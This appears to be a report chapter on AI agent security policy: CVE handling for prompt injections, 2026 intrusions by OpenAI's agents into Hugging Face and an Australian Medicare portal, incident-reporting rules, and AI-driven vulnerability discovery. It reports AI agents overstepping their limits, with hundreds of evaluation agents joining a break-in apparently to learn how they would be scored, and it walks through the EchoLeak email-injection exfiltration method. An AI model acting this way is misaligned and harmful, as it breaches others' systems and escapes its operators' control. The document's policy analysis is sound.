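In response to NIST's request, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) tried to measure the gap. Their paper, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, scores 16 frameworks, including ATLAS and OWASP's work on agents, on a three-point scale against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They wrote it on behalf of Crew Scaler, a small organisation that was still applying for nonprofit status.

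OWASP's work on agents had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. Across all the frameworks, coverage was weakest for the unpredictability of agents' behaviour, with an average score of 1.23, and data leakage, with 1.34. Five of the threats appeared in none of the frameworks.

The 65.3% is less impressive than it sounds. Nguyen and colleagues treat an average score of 2 as the minimum to expect, and they report that no framework covers a majority of any single category. That is hard to reconcile with 65.3% overall unless the percentage is the average score divided by the maximum of three. If so, OWASP averaged 1.96, just below the minimum, and a framework that ignored every threat would still get 33%.

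The list of threats is also weaker evidence than its precision suggests. An AI model generated about 1,700 candidates from a description of how such systems work, and one certified specialist did the initial review. Some of the results are familiar problems in a new setting, such as a malicious browser extension that captures the keystroke for "approve". Others arise only with several agents. For example, a person may approve one agent's request to update a customer's record without seeing that a second agent will make a payment and a third will change the accounts. This can happen without anyone deliberately hiding anything, even if each agent's own screen is accurate.

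The general finding, that frameworks written for single systems miss much of what happens between agents, is believable and agrees with the review by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, but companies shouldn't choose a framework based on the exact percentages. The response was still a good use of the comment window because it let three people give NIST a list to check its drafts against. It isn't yet clear whether NIST has used it.

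### When a prompt injection gets a CVE

Standards call for companies to handle vulnerabilities, but a flaw without a CVE identifier is easily overlooked. The CVE programme lets many vendors assign identifiers for flaws in their own products, so these vendors have considerable influence over which flaws in their AI agents enter the public record.

In June 2025 the security firm Aim Labs described an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak. The attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions written for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to open it. When she later asks Copilot a work question, it searches her mailbox, finds the attacker's email among the relevant messages and follows the instructions. Copilot then puts confidential text into the web address of an image. When her browser tries to load the image, it sends the text to the attacker.

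Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-32711 on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It still published the CVE because it had decided in 2024 to do so for critical flaws in its cloud services.

The same flaw in ChatGPT would probably not get a CVE. Under the policy that OpenAI (2025) published that November, the company generally assigns CVEs only for software it distributes, not for problems on its servers. The policy covers externally reported technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of OpenAI's systems, software or data, which would include a leak of somebody's email. It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and "policy bypasses".

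A prompt injection in an installed program would be treated differently. In 2025, an attacker could plant a message in a chat channel that made Cursor's coding assistant, which runs on the programmer's computer, rewrite its settings and run the attacker's commands. Users had to update the program to fix the flaw, which received CVE-2025-54135. The table shows how OpenAI's rules apply to comparable flaws in its own products.

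| Flaw in an OpenAI product | Compromises systems or data? | In distributed software? | CVE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant leaks a user's email | Yes | No | Generally not |
| Installed coding tool runs an attacker's commands | Yes | Yes | Generally yes |
| Jailbreak produces weapon instructions | No | No | No |

OpenAI's rule makes sense if the purpose of a CVE is to tell people what to patch, but customers of a hosted agent may also want one so they can search old logs for signs of a leak, or check how often a supplier's agents have had such problems before giving them access to the company's mail. The rule also makes leverage harder to measure, because outsiders can't count the flaws that direct search has removed from hosted agents. Changing the CVE programme's own rules would affect every participating vendor at once, so it is a better target for the community route than asking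 companies one at a time.

However, the programme would have to decide which flaws qualify for an identifier. If every successful prompt injection got one, Gray Swan's contest alone would have produced thousands, most of them for variations on a few weaknesses. Microsoft's practice of publishing only critical cloud flaws is a reasonable starting point.

### The intrusions of summer 2026

A CVE does little to help an organisation that finds someone else's AI agent has been inside its computers. This happened several times in 2026, with agents that AI companies were running themselves.

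Between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was evaluating its agents' hacking ability, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could then tell Hugging Face who was behind the intrusion, but Hugging Face already knew it had happened.

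In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to collect Australian public health data visited three government websites. It accessed public information but also got into private files containing general Medicare data, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack*. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor.

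| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | June |
| OpenAI learned of its agents' part | 20 July | August |
| Organisation learned of the intrusion | By 16 July, before OpenAI had traced it | September, from OpenAI |
| Who investigated | OpenAI, METR, Redwood Research | OpenAI, Australian government |

METR, which measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, are AI safety nonprofits. They published their reports on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to understand how the evaluation would score them. A security firm could have established which machines the agents entered, but AI safety researchers have spent years preparing to investigate why agents would do this. Few comment letters achieve such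 direct involvement, though it depended on OpenAI giving outsiders access.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the Australian prime minister's department ran a rapid review with the national cyber coordinator, the country's AI office and AI Safety Institute, its signals intelligence agency and Services Australia. Services Australia, which runs the Medicare portal, was helping to review its own response, because it had taken four days to investigate the intrusion and report it to the signals agency. The government has published the recommendations but not the findings, so outsiders can't judge whether this conflict of interest affected the review.

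Other organisations had long waits too. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the intrusion. It also says that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police on 18 July went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model in May. By the same account, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. The author counts more than 80. Mitiga sells security services and benefits from alarm, but the waiting times are specific enough for the companies to dispute if they are wrong.

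### Who had to be told

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to Australia's parliament in October that disclosing such incidents was up to them, and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, a Czech report based on Reuters.

Existing laws left this gap because legislators wrote them for other cases. Data breach laws generally require whoever holds the data to report a breach, since criminals don't report their own break-ins. In the Medicare case the holder was Services Australia, which apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, does require developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. But its definition of these incidents mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and developers report to a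 state office, not to the organisation whose computers the agent entered.

The same assumption appears in how people in the field use the term "incident reporting". *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop in May, defined it as formal notice to a designated government body. A government can warn others and look for patterns, but only the affected organisation can change its passwords and check what else the agent touched, so it needs to know quickly.

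### Proposals since the intrusions

On 16 October 2026, NIST issued joint guidance with CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), under the title *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator has set. Unlike an ordinary security incident, which targets a computer system, a control incident originates in the AI system itself, and an unauthorised payment or message can count even if no hacking is involved. The agencies also define a near-miss, which lets companies learn from failures that happened to do no harm.

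Several of the practices come close to what AI safety researchers have asked for. Developers should limit communication between agents to intended channels, watch for agents copying their own model, and keep agents away from the logs that record their behaviour. The practice on recovery covers incidents during training, when a careless repair could reward the behaviour that caused the incident or teach the model to hide it better. National Law Review summarises the advice for avoiding both as "training-safe recovery". An ordinary incident manual would have no reason to include this, because restoring a server from a backup doesn't train it to behave differently.

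The document says developers should tell every party whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were only a stepping stone to another target, and share timelines and transcripts with the people responding. Developers make voluntary reports to NIST and the NSA only after meeting their legal duties. The document gives victims no instructions of their own, but it does tell developers to notify them and set up a channel for hearing from them, so TechRadar's complaint that it neglects victims is only half right. The more serious weakness is that following the document is entirely voluntary.

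ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that feedback on the document came from Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium, which deals with agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment. A safety group that had joined the consortium could have tried to take part, but one waiting for a public comment period would have missed the chance.

There will be other chances to shape NIST's guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about the May event, which drew more than 400 people, confirms that the agency intends to update SP 800-61. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST is considering a separate part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, and that it will set up a community of interest to inform later guidance. A rule on telling affected outsiders would fit well in that part.

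Australia is considering making incident reporting mandatory for AI companies. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported on 25 September that the requirement might be part of AI laws starting in 2027. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament in early October and described new internal controls. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The recommendation on reporting, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", although news reports said that Australia would require AI companies to report incidents. The government also plans a regulator with power to fine companies and test their models, and is looking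 at a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious harm. HeadTopics reports that companies would have to inform affected parties within a set period, which is still undecided, and that those reporting on time could receive some protection from penalties.

That protection could ease the fear of liability that discourages companies from acknowledging flaw reports. A time limit alone might achieve less than it appears to. Suppose that 60 of the 84 days in the Medicare case passed before OpenAI noticed the intrusion (the split is invented). If the law had given OpenAI three days after discovery to report it, Australia would have heard on day 63. If the law had also required OpenAI to check its agents' logs every week, and the first check had caught the intrusion, Australia would have heard within about ten days. A limit that starts at discovery also gives companies a reason not to look closely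 for intrusions, so a good rule would set a standard for monitoring too.

The drafters will have to decide whether to count incidents in which an attacker hijacks an agent, as well as those in which the agent misbehaves on its own. Under the American definition, an agent that follows an attacker's prompt injection has been "instructed", so the result isn't a control incident. This distinction helps engineers decide whether to fix the agent's training or its defences, but it makes no difference to an organisation whose files the agent has opened. Australia's recommendation mentions both misaligned behaviour and "agentic cyber incidents", which is broad enough to cover hijacked agents if the final law keeps the wording. The government plans to bring the bill to parliament in 2027, so safety groups still have some months to submit views on the definition, the time limit or the duty to monitor.

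## AI models search the world's software for flaws, 2024 to November 2026

An AI agent that can break into a company's servers can also search them for weaknesses on the company's behalf. By 2026, models could do in a day the searches of ordinary software that had taken a specialist weeks, and they found flaws faster than people could repair them.

### From a suspicion to a repair

Before language models could do this work, the main automatic method was fuzzing, in which one program feeds another millions of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing is thorough, but an expert has to connect it to each part of the code. A language model can also read the code. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg, the lead developer of the data transfer tool curl, says AI tools detect when a comment describes something the code doesn't do, and can check code for platforms on which his project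 can't run its usual analysers.

In the invented image library, a model might read the function that copies a picture's colour table and flag a possible missing check on the table's length. To test this, it writes a malformed picture and opens it in a special build of the library that halts the program as soon as it accesses memory it shouldn't. If the program halts, the bug exists, and a person then has to decide whether it is a vulnerability. An attacker may have no way to reach that function, or the manual may already make programmers responsible for checking the length. The reviewer also looks for earlier reports of the same bug and judges how serious it is.

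If the report passes testing, the maintainer takes over. Stenberg verifies the claim again, assesses its importance, writes a patch, works out when the bug entered the code, writes an advisory and keeps the finder informed. Users then have to install the new version. More computing power speeds up the guessing and testing but helps much less with the later steps.

### First results, 2024 and 2025

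In late 2024 Google announced that Big Sleep, an AI agent built by Project Zero and Google DeepMind, had found a memory flaw in the widely used database SQLite. The developers fixed the flaw the day Google reported it to them, before it reached an official release. In July 2025 Google said that Big Sleep had helped find another SQLite flaw, which attackers already knew about and were preparing to use. In August Google announced 20 more flaws, mostly in open-source software. A human expert checked each one before Google reported it. Google has since added a second agent, CodeMender, which writes fixes.

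That same month DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws in 54 million lines of code without human help. The systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, far below the roughly $1,160 Google had paid per Chrome bounty a decade earlier. The comparison favours the systems, because their patches didn't need a maintainer's approval in the contest.

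### Project Glasswing as a funnel

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, giving about 50 organisations that build or maintain essential software early access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities, including one that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, even though OpenBSD's developers routinely look for bugs in their own code.

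By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Anthropic gave no total for how many the partners had fixed. It also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published what happened to the findings. Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) and eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026) give the May figures for all severities, and Anthropic (2026) has published newer ones. The table covers only the open-source scans.

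| Stage | High or critical, 22 May | All severities, 22 May | All severities, 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 75 | 97 | 629 |
| CVEs or GitHub advisories | 65 | 88 | 733 |

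Figures from different columns aren't directly comparable. A commenter on Schneier's blog compared 23,019 findings with 75 patches, but the 23,019 include minor flaws and the 75 don't. The first column also doesn't narrow strictly from row to row, because severity wasn't rated the same way throughout. Claude rated the 6,202 as high or critical, and reviewers agreed on 1,094 of the 1,752 they checked. For the 530, Anthropic used a human severity rating where it had one. The 733 in the last column are identifiers rather than flaws, since one finding can have both a CVE and a GitHub advisory.

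More than half of the reports reached maintainers without a human check (1,129 of 1,596 in May and 3,225 of 5,087 in November). Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, presumably to know early.

Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits its reporting, but its figures suggest that a later step limits it more. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and only 1,862 had gone to maintainers after this outside review. Some of the rest will be duplicates or bugs that Anthropic had already reported directly. Some maintainers had also asked the company to slow down, and according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, its staff consider how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more.

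Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic reported about 21 findings a day and maintainers patched about three. The number of findings reported but not patched rose from 1,499 to 4,458. Anthropic probably misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them, but even if it missed half of them, the backlog would have grown quickly. The backlog includes false positives, minor flaws and bugs that a maintainer may reasonably decide never to fix, so not all of it is dangerous.

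### Outside checks on the numbers

In June, Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck estimated in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) that Anthropic would need roughly 2.4 years to work through its backlog of 23,019 candidates at its rate of 1,596 reports in about 60 days. He accepted that many candidates would fail review and never need reporting. Since then Anthropic has added almost 15,000 candidates and reported about 3,500, so the estimate now looks optimistic.

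Garrity returned to the subject around the start of September. At that time, Anthropic claimed 26,153 candidate findings, and its public ledger of individual findings had 2,736 entries. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Garrity counted 202 fixed findings, or 0.8% of all candidates. That percentage is accurate, but most of the candidates had never reached a maintainer. Of the 2,298 ledger entries that maintainers had received and Anthropic had not withdrawn or marked as duplicates, about 9% had been fixed.

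He also found that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patches, more than twice as many as the ledger, so outsiders could not confirm half of them. The ledger may have been out of date, since it had received only two bulk updates. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had relied on AI to compile the ledger and had not checked it enough.

Another of Garrity's criticisms is weaker. He questioned Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real because Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than maintainers had fixed. But 245 is 9% of the ledger, about the share you would expect to be withdrawn if 91.4% were real. The comparison with fixes mainly shows that maintainers had fixed few findings. Anthropic also counts a finding as real if someone else has already reported it or the maintainer doesn't intend to fix it, so a high rate does not mean that most findings deserve a maintainer's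 time.

The severity ratings are a bigger problem. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. A maintainer can't tell from Claude's ratings which of the reports it labels high or critical to read first.

On 8 June, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that there was "something fishy about the data", and that Anthropic expected people to trust it without details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A reader replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he was complaining about.

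Anthropic doesn't appear to have answered him directly, but in its May update it had already given three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, some patches went uncounted, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applied by November, when every finding reported by 22 May was well past 90 days. Even if all 629 known patches were for those findings, they would cover only 39% of them. The remaining explanations are undercounting and overload, and maintainers' accounts support overload.

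Schneier was partly right about the lack of details. For each undisclosed finding, the ledger lists a one-way hash of the details, so people can later check that Anthropic hasn't changed them. The hash can't show that the flaw is real or serious. Anthropic has since published the details of many fixed flaws, but independent reviewers still can't examine most of the 37,966 candidates. There are good reasons to keep unpatched flaws secret, so a count of public repairs is more useful than a count of candidates.

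### Patch the Planet

OpenAI chose to spend more on the later steps. On 22 June it announced *Patch the Planet* (2026) with Trail of Bits, the security firm that came second in DARPA's contest. An engineer from the firm spends a week on each project, using OpenAI's most capable hacking models, and starts by asking the maintainers what they want examined. The engineer then reproduces each finding, removes duplicates, corrects the severity and, where possible, writes a patch. The maintainers see only the findings that pass this review, and they decide which patches to merge.

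Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* reports how much less work the search had come to require. An engineer asked GPT-5.5-Cyber to find remotely exploitable flaws in a heavily reviewed library. The model built a complete fuzzing laboratory in under a day, which the firm thought would have taken one of its specialists two or three weeks. Engineers also had models compare different programs that implement the same cryptographic standard. If two programs give different results for the same input, at least one may have a bug. This comparison used to take a lot of work because someone had to write the code to connect the programs.

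In the first week, the engineers submitted 64 sets of changes to 19 projects, and maintainers accepted 37. Some of the changes added tests or features rather than security fixes. By early November, Trail of Bits was working on 72 codebases and had reported 2,055 issues. It had patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had merged patches for 472, or 23% of all the issues reported. Anthropic's figure at the time was 12%.

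The two programmes count different things. Patch the Planet works with maintainers who applied for help, and its issues include ordinary bugs. Anthropic sent reports to 680 projects, many of which presumably hadn't asked for any. Still, one would expect the higher rate when the finder also supplies a fix. Available maintainers can work very fast, as when the team behind aiohttp, a Python networking library, wrote and merged eight fixes within hours of a private report. But two-thirds of Patch the Planet's issues had no patch by November, so even a firm that set out to write patches was finding bugs faster than it could fix them.

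### What it was like for curl

Stenberg's curl runs in phones, cars and televisions and has perhaps 30 billion installations. He works on it full-time, but no company owns it and only a few people review its security reports. People have tried nearly every kind of AI search on curl.

The first reports were mostly bad. The curl project had run a bounty since April 2019, and chatbots let people with no security knowledge submit plausible reports in the hope of payment. According to LWN, Stenberg tried several ways to deter them. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned some people, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that payments would stop on 31 January 2026 to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

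Around March the reports became good, which made them harder to manage, because a maintainer can reject nonsense quickly but may need days to handle a careful report of a real bug. By late May curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, and most were long and detailed. Stenberg, already working 50-hour weeks, wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time and that he worried about his colleagues.

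Three searches by or with AI companies give some idea of what each new one added.

| Search | What curl received | Confirmed vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, May 2026 | 5 claimed vulnerabilities, about 20 other bugs | 1 |
| Trail of Bits engineer, June 2026 | 22 issues of varying severity | 1 at first count |
| Anthropic's OSS-Scanner, November 2026 | 45 claimed vulnerabilities, 23 other bugs | 5 |

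Stenberg concluded from the first that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing". But he had already fixed 200 to 300 bugs with other AI tools, so the easy flaws were gone before Mythos searched the code. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox with Mythos, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found two Firefox versions earlier. Stenberg acknowledged that Mythos might do better on other code, and he urges every project to scan its code with some AI tool, because attackers will do the same.

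The June release of curl fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a project record, including one that was 25 years old. Paganini (2026), in *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet*, repeats a count by the security company AISLE, which credited itself with six, another AI company with three, and users of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models with one each. AISLE has an interest in that ranking, but the count does show that many groups were searching the same code at once, so a new group often finds flaws that someone else would soon have reported.

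After that release, curl took a break from handling vulnerability reports for all of July, which Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the result "fine" and the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. This is weak evidence that the reports didn't matter, since an attack could have gone unnoticed. But curl's confirmed flaws of the last few years have all been low or medium severity, and delaying those fixes by a month may well do less harm than losing an exhausted maintainer.

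In October curl joined OSS-Scanner, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg describes receiving 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email on 5 November. The team confirmed five, all of low severity, and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs and three not to be bugs. The patch suggested in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but that their threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability was far too low, though he noted that curl had recently raised its own. He would reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

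He also does not think that changing the programming language would remove most of the work. He estimates that a memory-safe language would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed so far in 2026.

### Whether attackers use what AI finds

A flaw that no attacker would ever use is hardly worth a maintainer's time. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, compared 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI with VulnCheck's records of attacks. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for vulnerabilities in general. The 1,061 came from a Berkeley research project and from Garrity's own list of flaws credited to Anthropic (VulnCheck, *State of Exploitation 1H 2026*, 2026).

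For Project Glasswing, he counted 126 published CVEs and one exploited flaw, in the publishing software Ghost. At the 1.3% rate you would expect between one and two, so this doesn't show that Glasswing's flaws are safer or more dangerous than others. The count is also early, because attackers often start using a flaw months after publication and most of Anthropic's findings weren't yet public.

Google's threat researchers reported larger changes, which Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises. The number of CVEs published each month more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Exploitation rose more slowly, with Google recording 141 exploited vulnerabilities in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Only 0.23% of the vulnerabilities published in 2026 had been exploited by August.

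Google's 0.23% doesn't contradict VulnCheck's 1.3%, because the two companies counted differently. VulnCheck collects reports of attacks from dozens of sources, and many of those attacks target WordPress plugins. It recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, some of them years old. Google used its own records, and its percentage covers only flaws published in 2026.

Google also compared the flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. Half of the AI group allowed an attacker to run commands from a distance, against 26% of the others. Its risk ratings differed too:

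| Google's risk rating | Probably found by AI | Found by other means |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39% | 69% |
| Medium | 58% | 28% |
| Higher (the remainder) | 3% | 3% |

AI search therefore found fewer trivial flaws, but no larger a share of the worst ones. The researchers thought the difference was largely due to where people aim these tools, since research programmes choose to examine sensitive code. The data also omit many flaws found by AI, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discoveries and cloud companies often fix their own servers without requesting an identifier.

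Publishing a flaw can still help attackers. An AI agent from the company Hacktron found a vulnerability in BeyondTrust's remote access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of publication, and five more groups followed within a week. Rescorla worried about break-ins like these, which follow public disclosure. AI may be speeding them up, since Google suspects that attackers use language models to turn patches and advisories into attacks.

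Attackers also use AI to search for flaws. In May 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build an attack on an unknown flaw. The attack bypassed two-factor login in a web administration tool. The criminals planned to use it widely, but Google told the vendor, which issued a patch. Mistakes in the attack had probably already limited its success. Because AI makes it easier for attackers to find flaws, some defenders' reports become more valuable.

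One incident suggests that a single patch can also shut out several attackers. OpenAI says it found a flaw in Firefox during a safety evaluation, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working exploits. It says the patch led to the withdrawal of five of the six registered Firefox entries. If those entries all relied on the same flaw, several skilled groups had found it independently and had no good substitute ready. That would be a counterexample to Schneier's old worry that attackers can just move to the next vulnerability. But the only account here is OpenAI's, and the company doesn't say what the contestants had planned.

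### What one more searcher adds

Suppose a volunteer project receives 30 valid reports a month and can fix ten, and that each fix averts $20,000 of expected harm (the numbers are invented). If a funded team sends ten more ordinary reports, it averts no further harm, because the project can still fix only ten. If one of those reports describes a flaw whose fix would avert $300,000 of expected harm, and the maintainers recognise its severity, fixing it in place of an ordinary flaw averts an extra $280,000. If the team instead writes and tests patches so that the project can fix five more ordinary flaws a month, it averts an extra $100,000 a month without finding any new flaws.

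Another person or organisation that runs a public model over a well-known project is therefore likely to add little. Stenberg expected that someone else would have found the same flaws if curl hadn't asked for the OSS-Scanner results. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that someone had patched before Anthropic reported them. People can add more if they can find serious flaws that the models miss, or can show a maintainer convincingly which of 30 reports to read first.

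Searching for flaws is more useful when the searcher can also fix them. Companies used one of Anthropic's public models to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. That is over three times as many as the open-source maintainers are known to have patched in about seven months, although the model was less capable than Mythos. New code is also a good target, because users don't have to install a patch if the developer fixes a flaw before release. OpenAI's researchers found three flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that Google fixed within days of their introduction.

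Volunteer-maintained software projects are short of people who can judge a flaw's severity, write an acceptable patch and review it. Trail of Bits says that removing duplicate reports is the easiest part to automate. False alarms and inflated severity are harder to deal with, because models tend to rate everything as critical unless they are given a description of what the project promises. The maintainers of pyca/cryptography, a Python library, had written such a description, and it sharply reduced the false alarms. A few pages like this improve every later scan by any tool that reads them. An AI safety group could take the community route cheaply by helping 100 projects write such pages, and it would not need a better model than anyone else's.

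Money for maintainers would also help, but not immediately. Stenberg wants companies that depend on curl to buy support contracts so that the project can pay more developers. New developers take time to learn the code, and a project can't safely give strangers the power to change it. In 2024, a volunteer who had helped xz, a compression tool used across Linux, for about two years planted a backdoor in it. A security firm with a reputation to lose can gain a maintainer's trust more quickly than an unknown volunteer, which is one advantage of Patch the Planet's design.

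Much less is known about the last step, when users install the fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when the project publishes a fix, but Anthropic warns that users may not have installed it. None of these programmes publishes a count of the machines it has made safer. An organisation that got routers, hospital systems or old phones to update automatically might avert more harm than one that found another thousand bugs. The need for this work grows as attackers get faster at turning a published patch into an attack.

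## The PHP flaws and the shorter disclosure deadlines, October and November 2026

Giving a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw makes sense if nobody else is likely to find it in the meantime, if attackers need weeks to turn a published patch into a working attack, and if the people who know about the flaw keep it secret. These assumptions held well enough for most software when Project Zero adopted its deadline in 2014. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter deadlines because they thought AI had made the first two false. An emergency over the programming language PHP had tested all three a few weeks earlier.

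The case for a shorter deadline depends heavily on how often two people find the same flaw. At RAND's 2017 estimate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is about 1.4% over 90 days and 0.5% over 30 days, so a shorter deadline would prevent very little. But if AI has raised the rate to 20% a month (an invented figure), the chance is 49% over 90 days and 20% over 30 days.

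The true rate is probably somewhere between these, but the public evidence is thin. Anthropic says it sees more rediscovery as models improve, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Google's *Expanding Transparency* says duplicate bounty reports are at 15 times their 2023 level, but duplicates would also increase if people sent in many more reports overall.

### PHP's ten-week secret

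PHP runs about 70% of websites, including those built with WordPress. In 2024 it had its first outside security audit in years, commissioned by the Sovereign Tech Agency, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While fixing the problems the auditors had found, a developer noticed signs of another one, in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory.

Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* explains how the first flaw, CVE-2026-109618, works. When a web request uses too much memory, PHP abandons it and jumps to its cleanup code. If PHP was building a list at that moment, the half-built list stays in memory, and the cleanup code treats the leftover bytes as valid. An attacker can craft the request to influence those bytes and run commands on the server. In a related flaw, CVE-2026-109619, PHP keeps using memory it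 has already released after a fatal error, so one request can interfere with the next. The two flaws became known as PHP2Shell.

In 2024 nobody knew how to attack the first flaw, and every proposed fix had a drawback, such as breaking other people's extensions. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題*, a Japanese report on the PHP project's post-mortem, says the developers wanted consensus but couldn't agree on a fix. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) adds that they feared releasing a bad fix, and that work stopped and restarted for months. The project later called this an organisational failure.

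The Foundation then asked Calif, a Californian security company, to audit PHP with OpenAI's tools. The table uses the post-mortem's dates. Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the times for the last two days.

| 2026 (times in UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 July | Calif begins its audit |
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack; OpenAI reports the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz, a security company owned by Google, reports another way to attack |
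| 18 September | OpenAI reports a further way |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The two CVE numbers spread online |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP announces the coming release, now a day early |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif posts a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 | Chainguard, a software supplier, publishes patched versions |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fixes |
| 22 October, 14:00 | Original release time |

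News reports disagree about whether Wiz found Calif's flaw, a different one or both, probably because there were two CVEs and several ways to exploit them. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*, OpenAI credits Wiz with independently finding both flaws. This is compatible with the post-mortem's record of another way to attack.

The two reports on 11 August are weak evidence of rediscovery, because Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI funded through Patch the Planet. Wiz's report is better evidence. It came 13 days after Calif's, although the flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. Infobae's *OpenAI detecta con IA dos fallas críticas de PHP* (2026) quotes Wiz as saying that, with the newest models, one researcher did in a week what would have taken a world-class team months.

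The maintainers treated the repair as their top priority from 11 August, but it still took 71 days because it required major changes to PHP's core. Wiz and Cloudflare helped with research, testing and protective measures. Linux distributions received the patches in advance so they could prepare their own packages.

### How the embargo failed

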